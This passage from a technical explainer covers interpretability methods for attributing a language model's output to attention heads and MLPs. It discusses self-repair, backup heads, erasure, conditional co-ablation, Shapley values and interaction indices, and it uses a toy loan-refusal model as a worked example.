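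The backups may not strictly be spares either. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names in ordinary text. The backups also began moving names on the indirect-object task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers receive. A head can therefore be inactive on one prompt and active on another.

### The Hydra effect

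McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer at the final token with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then recorded the change in the top token's logit and the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

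In "The Hydra Effect" (2023), McGrath et al. expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect suggested, because ablation should also disrupt the layers that follow. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, they removed the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, though sometimes only one later layer compensates.

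A study of the Chinchilla model measured self-repair by removing a layer, adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers, and comparing the sum with the removed layer's own direct effect. For the middle layers, these later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the two quantities explained 92% of the variance. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that self-repair in GPT-2 might come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

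Repair was most regular when the attention layer at layer 23 was removed. Almost all of the response came from late MLPs that normally suppress the top token and suppressed it less after the removal, so this layer is not a good example of a lost head being replaced.

### Erasure and anti-erasure

McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to distinguish backup from erasure. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u. With a backup, f is 0 when x is present and u when it is missing, so y is always u. With erasure, f is −x, so y is always 0. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though x supplies the intact network's whole output in the backup case and is fully cancelled by f in the erasure case.

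Erasure also has a counterpart in philosophy, an example Mueller uses to show that dependence isn't always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, yet the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in a network, a head can strongly affect an eraser, and the eraser can strongly affect the score, without the score depending on the head.

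Erasure is usually partial. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the later component no longer subtracts its 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this compensation anti-erasure and traced much of it to individual neurons in the last MLP. They tested one head in Llama-7B on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of these cases, the most helpful of the MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of that effect. The most helpful neurons vary from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the best-repaired tokens, so an auditor can't reuse one list of erasing neurons for every token.

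Newer models seem to do this far more generally than GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to write a vector that points partly opposite to the previous layer's. Their average cosine similarity is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and unrelated vectors of this length would be very close to 0. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, so research on GPT-2 alone would not have found it.

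Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous layer's output by scaling that output before the layer received it. The layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the output. When they removed the output, the layer often switched to writing in the direction of the missing output, most strongly in early layers.

A little algebra connects this to ablation. For small changes, a layer behaves roughly like a matrix, and along certain directions it responds to an input d by writing λd. After that layer, the stream contains

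d + λd = (1 + λ)d.

If λ is −1, the next layer cancels d completely, so removing d has no effect. If λ is 0.5, the next layer amplifies d, and removing it has 1.5 times the effect its size suggests. Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest and found values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5. The approximation is local, and those directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the output's variance. Still, the result suggests that one component's output can contain some parts that ablation undervalues and others that it overvalues.

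### Repair by rescaling

A head can seem to have a backup even when no component responds to its removal. Suppose a head supplies 0.6 of a score of 6, and removing it shrinks the final scale σ by a tenth. What remains is 5.4/0.9, which is 6 again. Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula. If all other components keep their outputs and σ′ is the new scale,

change in score = (σ/σ′ − 1) · score + (σ/σ′) · change in the head's direct effect.

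The first term is a gain on everything else, and the second is the expected loss, slightly magnified. The gain can offset the loss because the whole score is usually much larger than one head's part of it.

In the Pythia models, the attention and the MLP in each layer work in parallel, so only normalization comes after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. When they ablated one last-layer head, again on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalization's divisor σ shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

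Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Elsewhere, Rushing and Nanda describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. They limited each value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and advise treating the figure as a rough indication. An auditor can prevent the rescaling by freezing σ during the ablation.

### How reliable the repair is

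The early studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, with a million tokens for each of the smaller models. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had positive repair on average, in every model family tested. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing the head still lowered the logit.

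Self-repair varies a great deal around its average. Across 5,000 tokens, some heads in Pythia-410M had almost no repair on some tokens and more than full repair on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For a few heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablating them. A bank's risk department could estimate a head's average repair over many applications, but that average would be little help in explaining one applicant's refusal.

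Nobody has settled why self-repair exists. McGrath and colleagues speculate that parts of a network sometimes fail during training, so gradient descent favours robustness. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that each layer improves a draft answer held in the residual stream, so a later head does the job if an earlier one has not. They also report evidence against this hypothesis. For example, no later heads seemed to replace the heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. Some repair is just a side effect of ablation, as with rescaling, so the word "repair" shouldn't be taken to imply a purpose.

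### Conditional co-ablation

A dormant backup has no effect until something else is missing. Conditional co-ablation, a method published in July 2026, therefore measures every candidate twice. It starts from a primary set, the components already known to matter, and then:

1. removes each candidate from the intact model and measures the effect;
2. removes the primary set;
3. removes each candidate again, with the primary set still gone, and measures the further effect;
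4. ranks the candidates by how much their effect grew.

With A as the primary set, the toy model gives:

| Candidate | Effect with A present | Effect with A gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 |

Single ablation ranks C above B, while measuring growth identifies B. The growth of 4 equals the interaction between A and B from the previous section. For a larger primary set, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of its interactions with each member and each group of members in that set. The two measurements give this sum, so its terms don't need to be computed separately.

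In a real model, the method measures effects on the whole vocabulary instead of one score. The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. This variance reveals backups with effects in unexpected directions, but it has no sign, so the auditor still has to check whether a backup makes "deny" more likely.

A short proof shows why measurements on the intact model may not be enough. Let the output be

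q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and the backup's activation b is 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup does nothing, and its gradient, 1 − q, is zero. A component with no connection to the output can have the same activation, the same zero gradient and the same zero effect, so no score based on these measurements can tell the two apart. Once q is 0, the output is simply b. (The toy model's B is easier to spot, because the score has a gradient of 4 with respect to b even though B is off.)

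The main test used GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. The task was to find the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.815 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the primary set was removed, without subtracting their effect before removal, gave 0.758. Freezing the normalization did not remove the signal, so rescaling doesn't explain it. With wrong primary sets, matched for depth and damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, which is below chance.

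A second test measured incompleteness, the gap between how much the full model and an isolated circuit lose when the primary set is removed. Adding the heads the method selected reduced this gap from 0.75 to 0.21. In another set of results for the same task, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and the best attribution baseline was 0.665, so the direction of both findings is more certain than their size.

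The ranking is good, but a high rank doesn't prove that a head is a backup, since only four of the top eight heads were known backups. Real backups are also somewhat active before anything is removed. Measuring which heads tend to be active together with the name movers, without removing any, gave 0.93. Growth agreed with a separate measure of repair on 11 of 12 new test cases, drawn from four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2. In all eight other models, the selected heads completed the circuit better than random ones, but they did better than heads chosen by single ablation in only five.

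### The cost of testing sets

To rule out every hidden cause, an auditor would have to test every subset of the components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Even testing only small subsets soon takes a lot of compute. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, adding one component at a time and choosing the one with the largest further effect. This can miss perfect duplicates, because removing either one has no effect while the other remains, so neither ranks highly at the first step. Conditional co-ablation needs only two runs per candidate plus one for the primary set, which took six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU with 48 prompts. But it needs a primary set as a starting point.

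Direct logit attribution can suggest a starting set of heads. A head that writes a lot towards "deny" but has little effect when removed is a natural candidate, as A is in the toy model. The set doesn't have to be complete. On the indirect-object task, one of the three name movers was enough to find the backups about as well as all three, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. This approach would also overlook duplicates that work only through a later component, since they may write nothing along the answer direction.

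Xu (2026) instead groups heads that tend to be active together, removes each whole group, and compares the damage with that from removing matched random groups. This control is necessary because removing many heads at once does some damage whichever heads they are. In two models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the groups did more damage than removing the random ones.

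Damage from removing components together is evidence of redundancy only if it exceeds the sum of their single effects. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads and eight backup heads one at a time lowers the score by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect is roughly equal to the sum of the single effects. In the toy model, the single effects of A and B sum to 0, but their joint effect is 4.

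### What a null result shows

If removing a head leaves the score unchanged, the score for that prompt does not depend on the head, given that replacement and with later components free to respond. That is a complete answer for someone who plans to delete the head. It does not establish that the head took no part in the refusal, or that it would stay unimportant after other changes to the model. Further measurements can narrow down the reason:

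| Reason for the zero | Direct effect | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup replaces the head | Large | Hold later components at their original outputs |
| A later component erased what the head wrote | Large | The same |
| Normalization rescales the rest | Moderate | Freeze σ |
| The head is itself a dormant backup | None | Remove the active component first |
| An active duplicate feeds the same saturated component | Often none | Remove both |
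| The head has no role | None | No test changes the zero |

Holding later components fixed exposes both of the first two rows but doesn't distinguish them, which requires comparing the later component's direct effect before and after the removal. A backup's direct effect rises from around zero, while an eraser's rises from a negative value towards zero. The difference affects the explanation given to the applicant, because the removed head supplied part of the refusal only if the later component is a backup.

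Mueller also recommends the opposite intervention, activating a component that is off. Setting b to 1 in the toy model while A stays on raises the score from 6 to 10, so B can support "deny". This avoids guessing which component to remove first, but it shows only what B could do, and plenty of components might raise the score if forced on. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of removal, also gives B credit because some orders remove A first.

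How much redundancy and self-repair matter depends on the audit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so a head that loses most of its measured effect to repair may still stand out. They expect errors mainly for borderline components and for narrow sets of prompts where repair happens to be complete. Mueller is less willing to accept these errors, because models may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and ablating one component at a time would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

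## Shapley values for components

Removing A or B alone from the toy model changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 4. An auditor dividing credit has to decide how much of that drop to assign to each. To compute Shapley values, the auditor adds the components to an empty model one at a time, records how much the score changes when each one enters, and averages each component's changes over every possible order.

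### The value function and the formula

The calculation starts from a value function v, which assigns a number to every set of components. Let v(S) be the score when the components in S work normally and all others output zeros. Component B can respond to component A, so B switches on whenever B is in S and A is not.

| Set S | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
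| v(S) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When component i joins S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. With n components, the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The toy model has six orders:

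| Order of entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Whichever of A and B enters first gets 4, and the other gets nothing. Each row starts with the empty model and ends with the full one, so each row sums to 6, and the averages do too. But B, which wrote nothing in the actual run, gets as much credit as A.

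### Why the axioms leave only one average

Completeness, null player, symmetry and additivity together determine the Shapley value. Suppose a game is worth d if all of a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Components outside T never change the value, so they get 0 by null player. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness each share is d/|T|. Any value function that starts at 0 is a sum of such games, one for each nonempty set, so by additivity a component's Shapley value is the sum of its shares in those games.

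Game theorists call the d for each set T its Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of v(T) that the dividends of T's smaller subsets don't account for. In the toy model the dividends are 4 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for the pair A and B. All the others are 0. A's Shapley value is therefore its own 4 plus half of the pair's −4, which is 2.

Without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow other ways to divide credit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of the product x₁x₂x₃, with every variable going from 0 to 1. Changing the variables in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the third variable all the credit. This division is complete and additive and gives null players nothing, but the Shapley value gives each variable ⅓.

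Critics question the additivity axiom most. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Without additivity, an auditor could divide the total equally among all components that aren't null players, so a head that adds 0.01 would get as much as one that adds 5.

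Additivity is useful for a transformer because the target score is one logit minus another, so a component's contribution to the score equals its contribution to "deny" minus its contribution to "approve". Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give a similar reason for additivity in *Neuron Shapley*. Hospitals that can't share patient data could each compute the contributions to a model's performance on their own patients, and someone else could add up the results.

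### The choice of value function

The four axioms fix the averaging once there is a value function, but they don't fix the value function. In the toy model, four reasonable choices give these shares of the total:

| What v(S) measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, with B free to respond | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score, with B held at its actual output of 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Probability of "deny" rather than "approve" | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
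| Whether the score exceeds 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the bank refuses an application only if the score exceeds 5. Adding C then changes the decision in four of the six orders, because neither A nor B can reach the cutoff without C. The second row matches direct logit attribution. All four rows satisfy the axioms, each for its own v. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the same issue for logistic regression, where an analyst can explain the log-odds, the probability or the final accept-or-reject decision.

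Sundararajan and Najmi say that this freedom makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That is too strong if the auditor has a reason for choosing a particular v, but the axioms can't justify the choice. Published work on components varies a lot in its choice of v. Ghorbani and Zou replace absent parts with their average output and measure accuracy. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also uses network performance. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, and replaces the absent ones with those from a contrasting prompt. Three players form only eight sets, so the paper computes the Shapley values exactly.

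Some studies base their values on something other than the model's output. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its values for heads from a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct, then tests them by zeroing heads. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) build a value function for input tokens that needs less computation, using attention weights and gradients. They acknowledge that a new value function defines a new game, which is only a proxy for the original.

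Researchers have a longer-running dispute about how to fill in the absent parts when the parts are input features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. When both are 1, learning the second input raises the expected output from ½ to 1 if the analyst averages over absent inputs given the present ones, so the ignored input gets a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst instead draws absent inputs without regard to the present ones, as an intervention would, the ignored input gets 0. Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional method.

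Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, prefer the conditional average because independent draws produce impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22. For components, intervention seems the better choice, and zero, mean and resample ablation are already interventions. Drawing an absent head's output from runs that match the heads still present could make the resulting states more natural, but it could also give credit to a head whose output nothing uses, just because that head is correlated with one that matters.

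A drawback of Shapley values is that they depend on the model's behavior in many unnatural states. In a random order, a component is equally likely to enter at any position, so about half of its marginal contributions come from a model with more than half of its components missing. The average gives these contributions the same weight as those measured when the transformer is nearly intact.

### Capacity, or this decision

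Giving A and B equal credit makes sense because the model can use either to produce the same 4 units, so B is worth as much as A to someone who doesn't know which will be available. This redundancy matters to an engineer who wants to stop the model from refusing such applications, because removing only A won't work.

The equal credit is wrong as an account of one applicant's refusal, because B was off in that run. All of B's credit comes from orders in which it enters before A, and these correspond to runs that did not take place. A bank that told the applicant that B supplied a third of the refusal would be describing an effect that B can have but did not have in this case.

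*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces misleading values for input features to a similar cause. Game theory accepts every coalition, but perhaps some sets of features shouldn't count in an explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs, a feature that belongs to no minimal rule for the prediction can outrank one that does. But this test of relevance wouldn't exclude B. Keeping B and C intact guarantees a score of 6 whether or not A is present, and neither B nor C is enough alone, so B belongs to a minimal rule.

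Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings in certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People explain the wings by the temperature, which is necessary, even when they know which mutation the beetle has. With the cutoff of 5, C is like the temperature, and A and B are like the mutations. The Shapley value also ranks C first, but Kumar and colleagues object to dividing such an outcome into amounts at all.

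Idle components also reduce the credit given to active ones. Suppose the toy model had three complete backups, each switching on only if A and the earlier backups are off. Every output in the actual run would be the same, but A would split the credit of 4 equally with the three backups and get 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for input features under conditional averaging, where counting an exact copy of one feature as a separate player also changes the other features' values. An auditor comparing two versions of a model could therefore see A's Shapley value halve even though A does the same thing in both.

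### Does layer order justify a fixed order?

No single order gives A and B 2 each. The average hides the fact that the answer is always 4 and 0, one way round or the other. If some orders make more sense than others, the auditor could use only those. Frye and colleagues generalize the Shapley value by giving each order π a weight w(π), with weights that sum to 1:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × (i's marginal contribution in order π).

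Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy the completeness, null player and additivity axioms but not symmetry. When ordering the components, the analyst can put causes before their effects, which gives more credit to root causes, or effects before their causes, which gives more credit to immediate causes.

Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values on a model that predicts income from census data. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but the largest asymmetric one when age, sex, native country and race entered before features such as marital status and occupation. On synthetic university admissions data, they put the applicant's department before gender. Gender received no credit when it affected admission only through the choice of department, but it did receive credit when unrecorded referrals also favoured men.

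Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the analyst's prior knowledge as a serious limitation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes an alternative that keeps causal knowledge but separates each feature's direct and indirect effects. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both methods and requires the user to supply the causal order.

The order of components is clear, because A's output can change B's but not the reverse. However, Frye and colleagues designed their weights for causal structure in the data, which they distinguish from the model's own computation. So an auditor who wants to use layer order needs a separate argument for it.

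It helps to work out what layer order would give. Add the components from the first layer to the last, with a reference of zero and σ frozen. When component i enters, everything before it is intact, so it receives its normal input and writes its normal output cᵢ. Everything after it is still silent. The score therefore changes by

cᵢ · u / σ,

which is its direct logit attribution. In the toy model this gives 4, 0 and 2. The elaborate average over orders has collapsed into a projection that takes one run to compute. Components at earlier positions in the prompt get 0, since they have no direct effect.

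Layer order also brings back the problem with erasure. If a head writes 4 and a later head responds by writing −4, layer order credits them with 4 and −4. Averaging over both orders gives 2 and −2, because the later head has nothing to erase when it is added first, and both heads then get 0. Always adding the last layer first credits B with 4 and A with 0 in the toy model. In a real model, it would also run late layers on inputs they don't normally receive.

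A transformer's architecture determines which components can influence which, but not the order in which to credit them. Layer order is appropriate if the auditor wants to know what each component added to the contributions of earlier ones in this run. In that case, the auditor might as well use direct logit attribution and report it under that name.

### From orders to paths

In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to players who can take part to any degree, and integrated gradients apply their method to models. To explain the link, Sundararajan and Najmi divide each variable's move from its reference value to its actual value into m equal steps, treat each step as a player, and average its contribution over random orders of all the steps. When m is large, in nearly every order the variables have all moved by about the same fraction at any point, so the model's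 inputs stay close to the straight path from the reference to the actual state. In the limit, the average contributions of each variable's steps add up to its integrated gradient.

The two methods can agree. Give each toy component a dial from 0 to 1 that scales its output, with α for A, β for B and γ for C, and let B respond to what A lets through. The score is then

4(α + β(1 − α)) + 2γ.

Along the straight path, all three dials equal t. The gradients for α and β are both 4(1 − t), which averages to 2, and the gradient for γ is always 2. These averages equal the Shapley values because the score is linear in each dial separately. The two methods give different results for (x₁ + x₂)³ with actual values of 5 and 1 and a reference of 0. Integrated gradients divide the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the actual values, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

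Sundararajan and Najmi prove uniqueness results for both the Shapley value and integrated gradients when the reference is a single baseline. Their proof for the Shapley value requires that a variable's credit never fall when the variable rises and the function is increasing in it. Their proof for integrated gradients requires that variables share credit proportionally when the function depends only on their sum. They also warn against applying the Shapley value one layer at a time. If a network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, with all three going from 0 to 1, the layered method gives them ¼, ¼ and ½. A network that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first computes the same function, but the layered method gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each variable ⅓ in both cases.

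### Estimation by sampling

GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which form 2¹⁵⁶ sets, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Nobody can measure them all, so researchers sample:

1. Draw a random order.
2. Remove the components one at a time in that order and record each change in the value.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each component's changes.

Each order takes about n runs and gives one measurement for every component. In the toy model, A's measurements are 0 or 4 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 2. The standard error is 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. For GPT-2 small, 100 orders would take 15,600 runs. The estimated values add up to the exact total after any number of complete orders, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual values have converged.

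KernelSHAP, another common method, fits the values by regression. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies it to text and image tokens, describes the procedure. It models v(S) − v(∅) as the sum of the contributions of the members of S and gives most weight to very small and very large sets. For a set of s components, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (n − s) ].

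With every set included, the best fit is exactly the Shapley value.

Ghorbani and Zou save computation in two further ways, each of which cut it by roughly a factor of ten. First, when removing components in a given order, they stop once the network's performance falls below a threshold and count the remaining components' contributions in that order as zero. Second, they stop sampling a component once they are confident whether it belongs among the top k. In a vision network whose components were 2,976 filters, estimates from the second method had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

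Early stopping suits accuracy, which has a floor, better than it suits the score for a single refusal, because a badly damaged transformer can still produce a large difference between two logits. It can also change what the estimate measures. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) stop each order once fewer than half the heads remain, so that the estimates reflect a mostly intact network. Under this rule, only the first removal in each order would count in the toy model, and A and B would both get 0, as they do under single ablation.

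### What the estimates have found

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The highest-ranked filters therefore matter as a group. They also applied the method to a face recognition model that performed badly on Black women, and found a few filters responsible for the disparity. Zeroing them reduced it without much loss of overall accuracy.

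Held and Yang looked for attention heads that hurt performance. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on a task in English and tested it in other languages. Their value function was accuracy on 512 examples with absent heads zeroed, and they removed the heads with negative Shapley values. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads chosen by gradient size.

On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the Shapley method did better by 0 to 3.5 percentage points across 15 languages, averaging about 1.1. On labelling parts of speech, it found no harmful heads in seven of 13 languages. It beat the gradient method by 1.5 to 2.2 points in five others and by 13.7 in Chinese. Removing 18 heads for Chinese raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, though removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%.

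Averaging over orders may contribute little to these margins. Held and Yang point out that the gradient measure has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Single ablation has a sign and takes far less compute than Shapley values, so a comparison with it would have shown how much the averaging added.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) computed Shapley values for the attention heads of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. Many groups matched categories from linguistics, such as limits on which phrases a question can ask about, but irregular past participles were grouped with rules for words like "ever". Removing a construction's top heads tended to hurt performance on other constructions in its group more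 than on those outside it. The values describe adapted models, because they first trained a small add-on to judge grammar.

COAR, from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, drops the axioms and aims at prediction. It ablates random sets of components, records the score each time, and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per component. To test it, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets and correlated the actual scores with the predicted ones:

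| Model | Share ablated | COAR | Single ablation | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

All three are image models, and the last is a transformer. COAR used 100,000 ablated runs for ResNet-50, compared with the 22,720 needed to ablate each component once. But Shah and colleagues report that COAR still did better with two to five times fewer runs. They also report good predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

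COAR's coefficients depend on how many components it ablates at a time. Suppose each component in the toy example is missing with probability p. A adds 4 to the score only when B is missing, so its coefficient, the average difference it makes, is 4p. If p is 0.5, A and B get 2 each, as with the Shapley value. If p is 0.05, they get 0.2 each and C still gets 2. With small ablations, COAR therefore predicts the effect of removing a few components, but gives little credit to components that fully back each other up. Its coefficients also don't necessarily sum to the score.

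### Reporting interactions separately

A single number per component can hide a lot, as Kumar and colleagues show with a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Leaving out any input makes the expected output zero, so every input gets exactly 1/d of the output, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of a further change. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, an input has a Shapley value of 2, but raising the input further would lower the output.

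An auditor can keep the joint effects separate. The interaction between i and j, given a set S that contains neither, is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

For A and B this is −4 whether or not C is present. (The interaction in the section on ablation was +4 because it counted losses.) Interaction indices average this quantity over sets in different ways. One of them, the Shapley-Taylor index, assigns 4 to A, 4 to B, 2 to C and −4 to the pair A and B when it covers single components and pairs. The sum is still 6, and the negative entry shows that A and B are redundant, which the Shapley values of 2, 2 and 2 don't show, but it doesn't show which of the two was active.

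*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that methods for computing Shapley-Taylor and similar indices were infeasible for its larger problems because they list every possible interaction. ProxySPEX instead measures the model on random sets of parts, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the main interactions from the trees. It works best when interactions among many parts come with interactions among fewer of the same parts, and it does poorly on functions without this structure.

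*ProxySPEX* tested the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with zero ablation and with accuracy on history questions as the value. The tests covered three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the model. At each pruning level, the heads the method kept gave higher accuracy than those chosen by a linear model or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the deeper layers, so a list of individual contributions would leave out more there than in earlier layers.

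The value function matters as much for interactions as for single contributions. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes Harsanyi dividends for heads, but its value function is the entropy of the positions they attend to most. This measures how varied those positions are, not how the heads affect the output. The paper's formula for pairs also has the opposite sign from its general definition, so a head gains importance by duplicating others. The reported dividend for nearly every pair in BERT's first layer is 6.215, the natural logarithm of the number of examples, 500. The formula gives this value whenever neither head in a pair repeats a pattern across examples, so the apparent redundancy probably reflects the sample size.

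## How statisticians divide explained variance

Statisticians averaged contributions over orders of entry decades before anyone did so with attention heads. They used the method in regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, the predictors, to measure how much of the outcome's variance each predictor explains. That question has one answer when the predictors are uncorrelated but several when they are correlated, and statisticians have argued over those answers since at least 1960.

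### Two correlated predictors

Let the outcome be

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + error,

where the error is uncorrelated with the predictors. If each predictor has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance they explain together is

β₁² + β₂² + 2β₁β₂ρ.

When ρ is 0, the last term disappears. X₁ then explains β₁² and X₂ explains β₂², whichever enters the regression first, and all the measures below agree. Otherwise, that term depends on both predictors, and someone has to decide how to divide it between them.

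With coefficients of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the explained variance is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. If the error has a variance of 3, the outcome's total variance is 10 and R² is 0.7. There are at least five ways to calculate how much of the 7 belongs to X₁.

Suppose X₁ enters first. On average, X₂ rises by half a unit for each unit rise in X₁, so X₁ alone predicts Y with a slope of 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. It explains 2.5² = 6.25 of Y's variance.

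Now suppose X₁ enters last. X₂ alone has a slope of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and explains 4. Adding X₁ raises the explained variance to 7, so X₁ gets 3.

The LMG share is the average over both orders, (6.25 + 3)/2 = 4.625. This is the Shapley value with explained variance as the value function.

The Hoffman-Pratt product is a predictor's coefficient times its covariance with the outcome. X₁ has a coefficient of 2 and a covariance of 2.5 with Y, so its share is 2 × 2.5 = 5.

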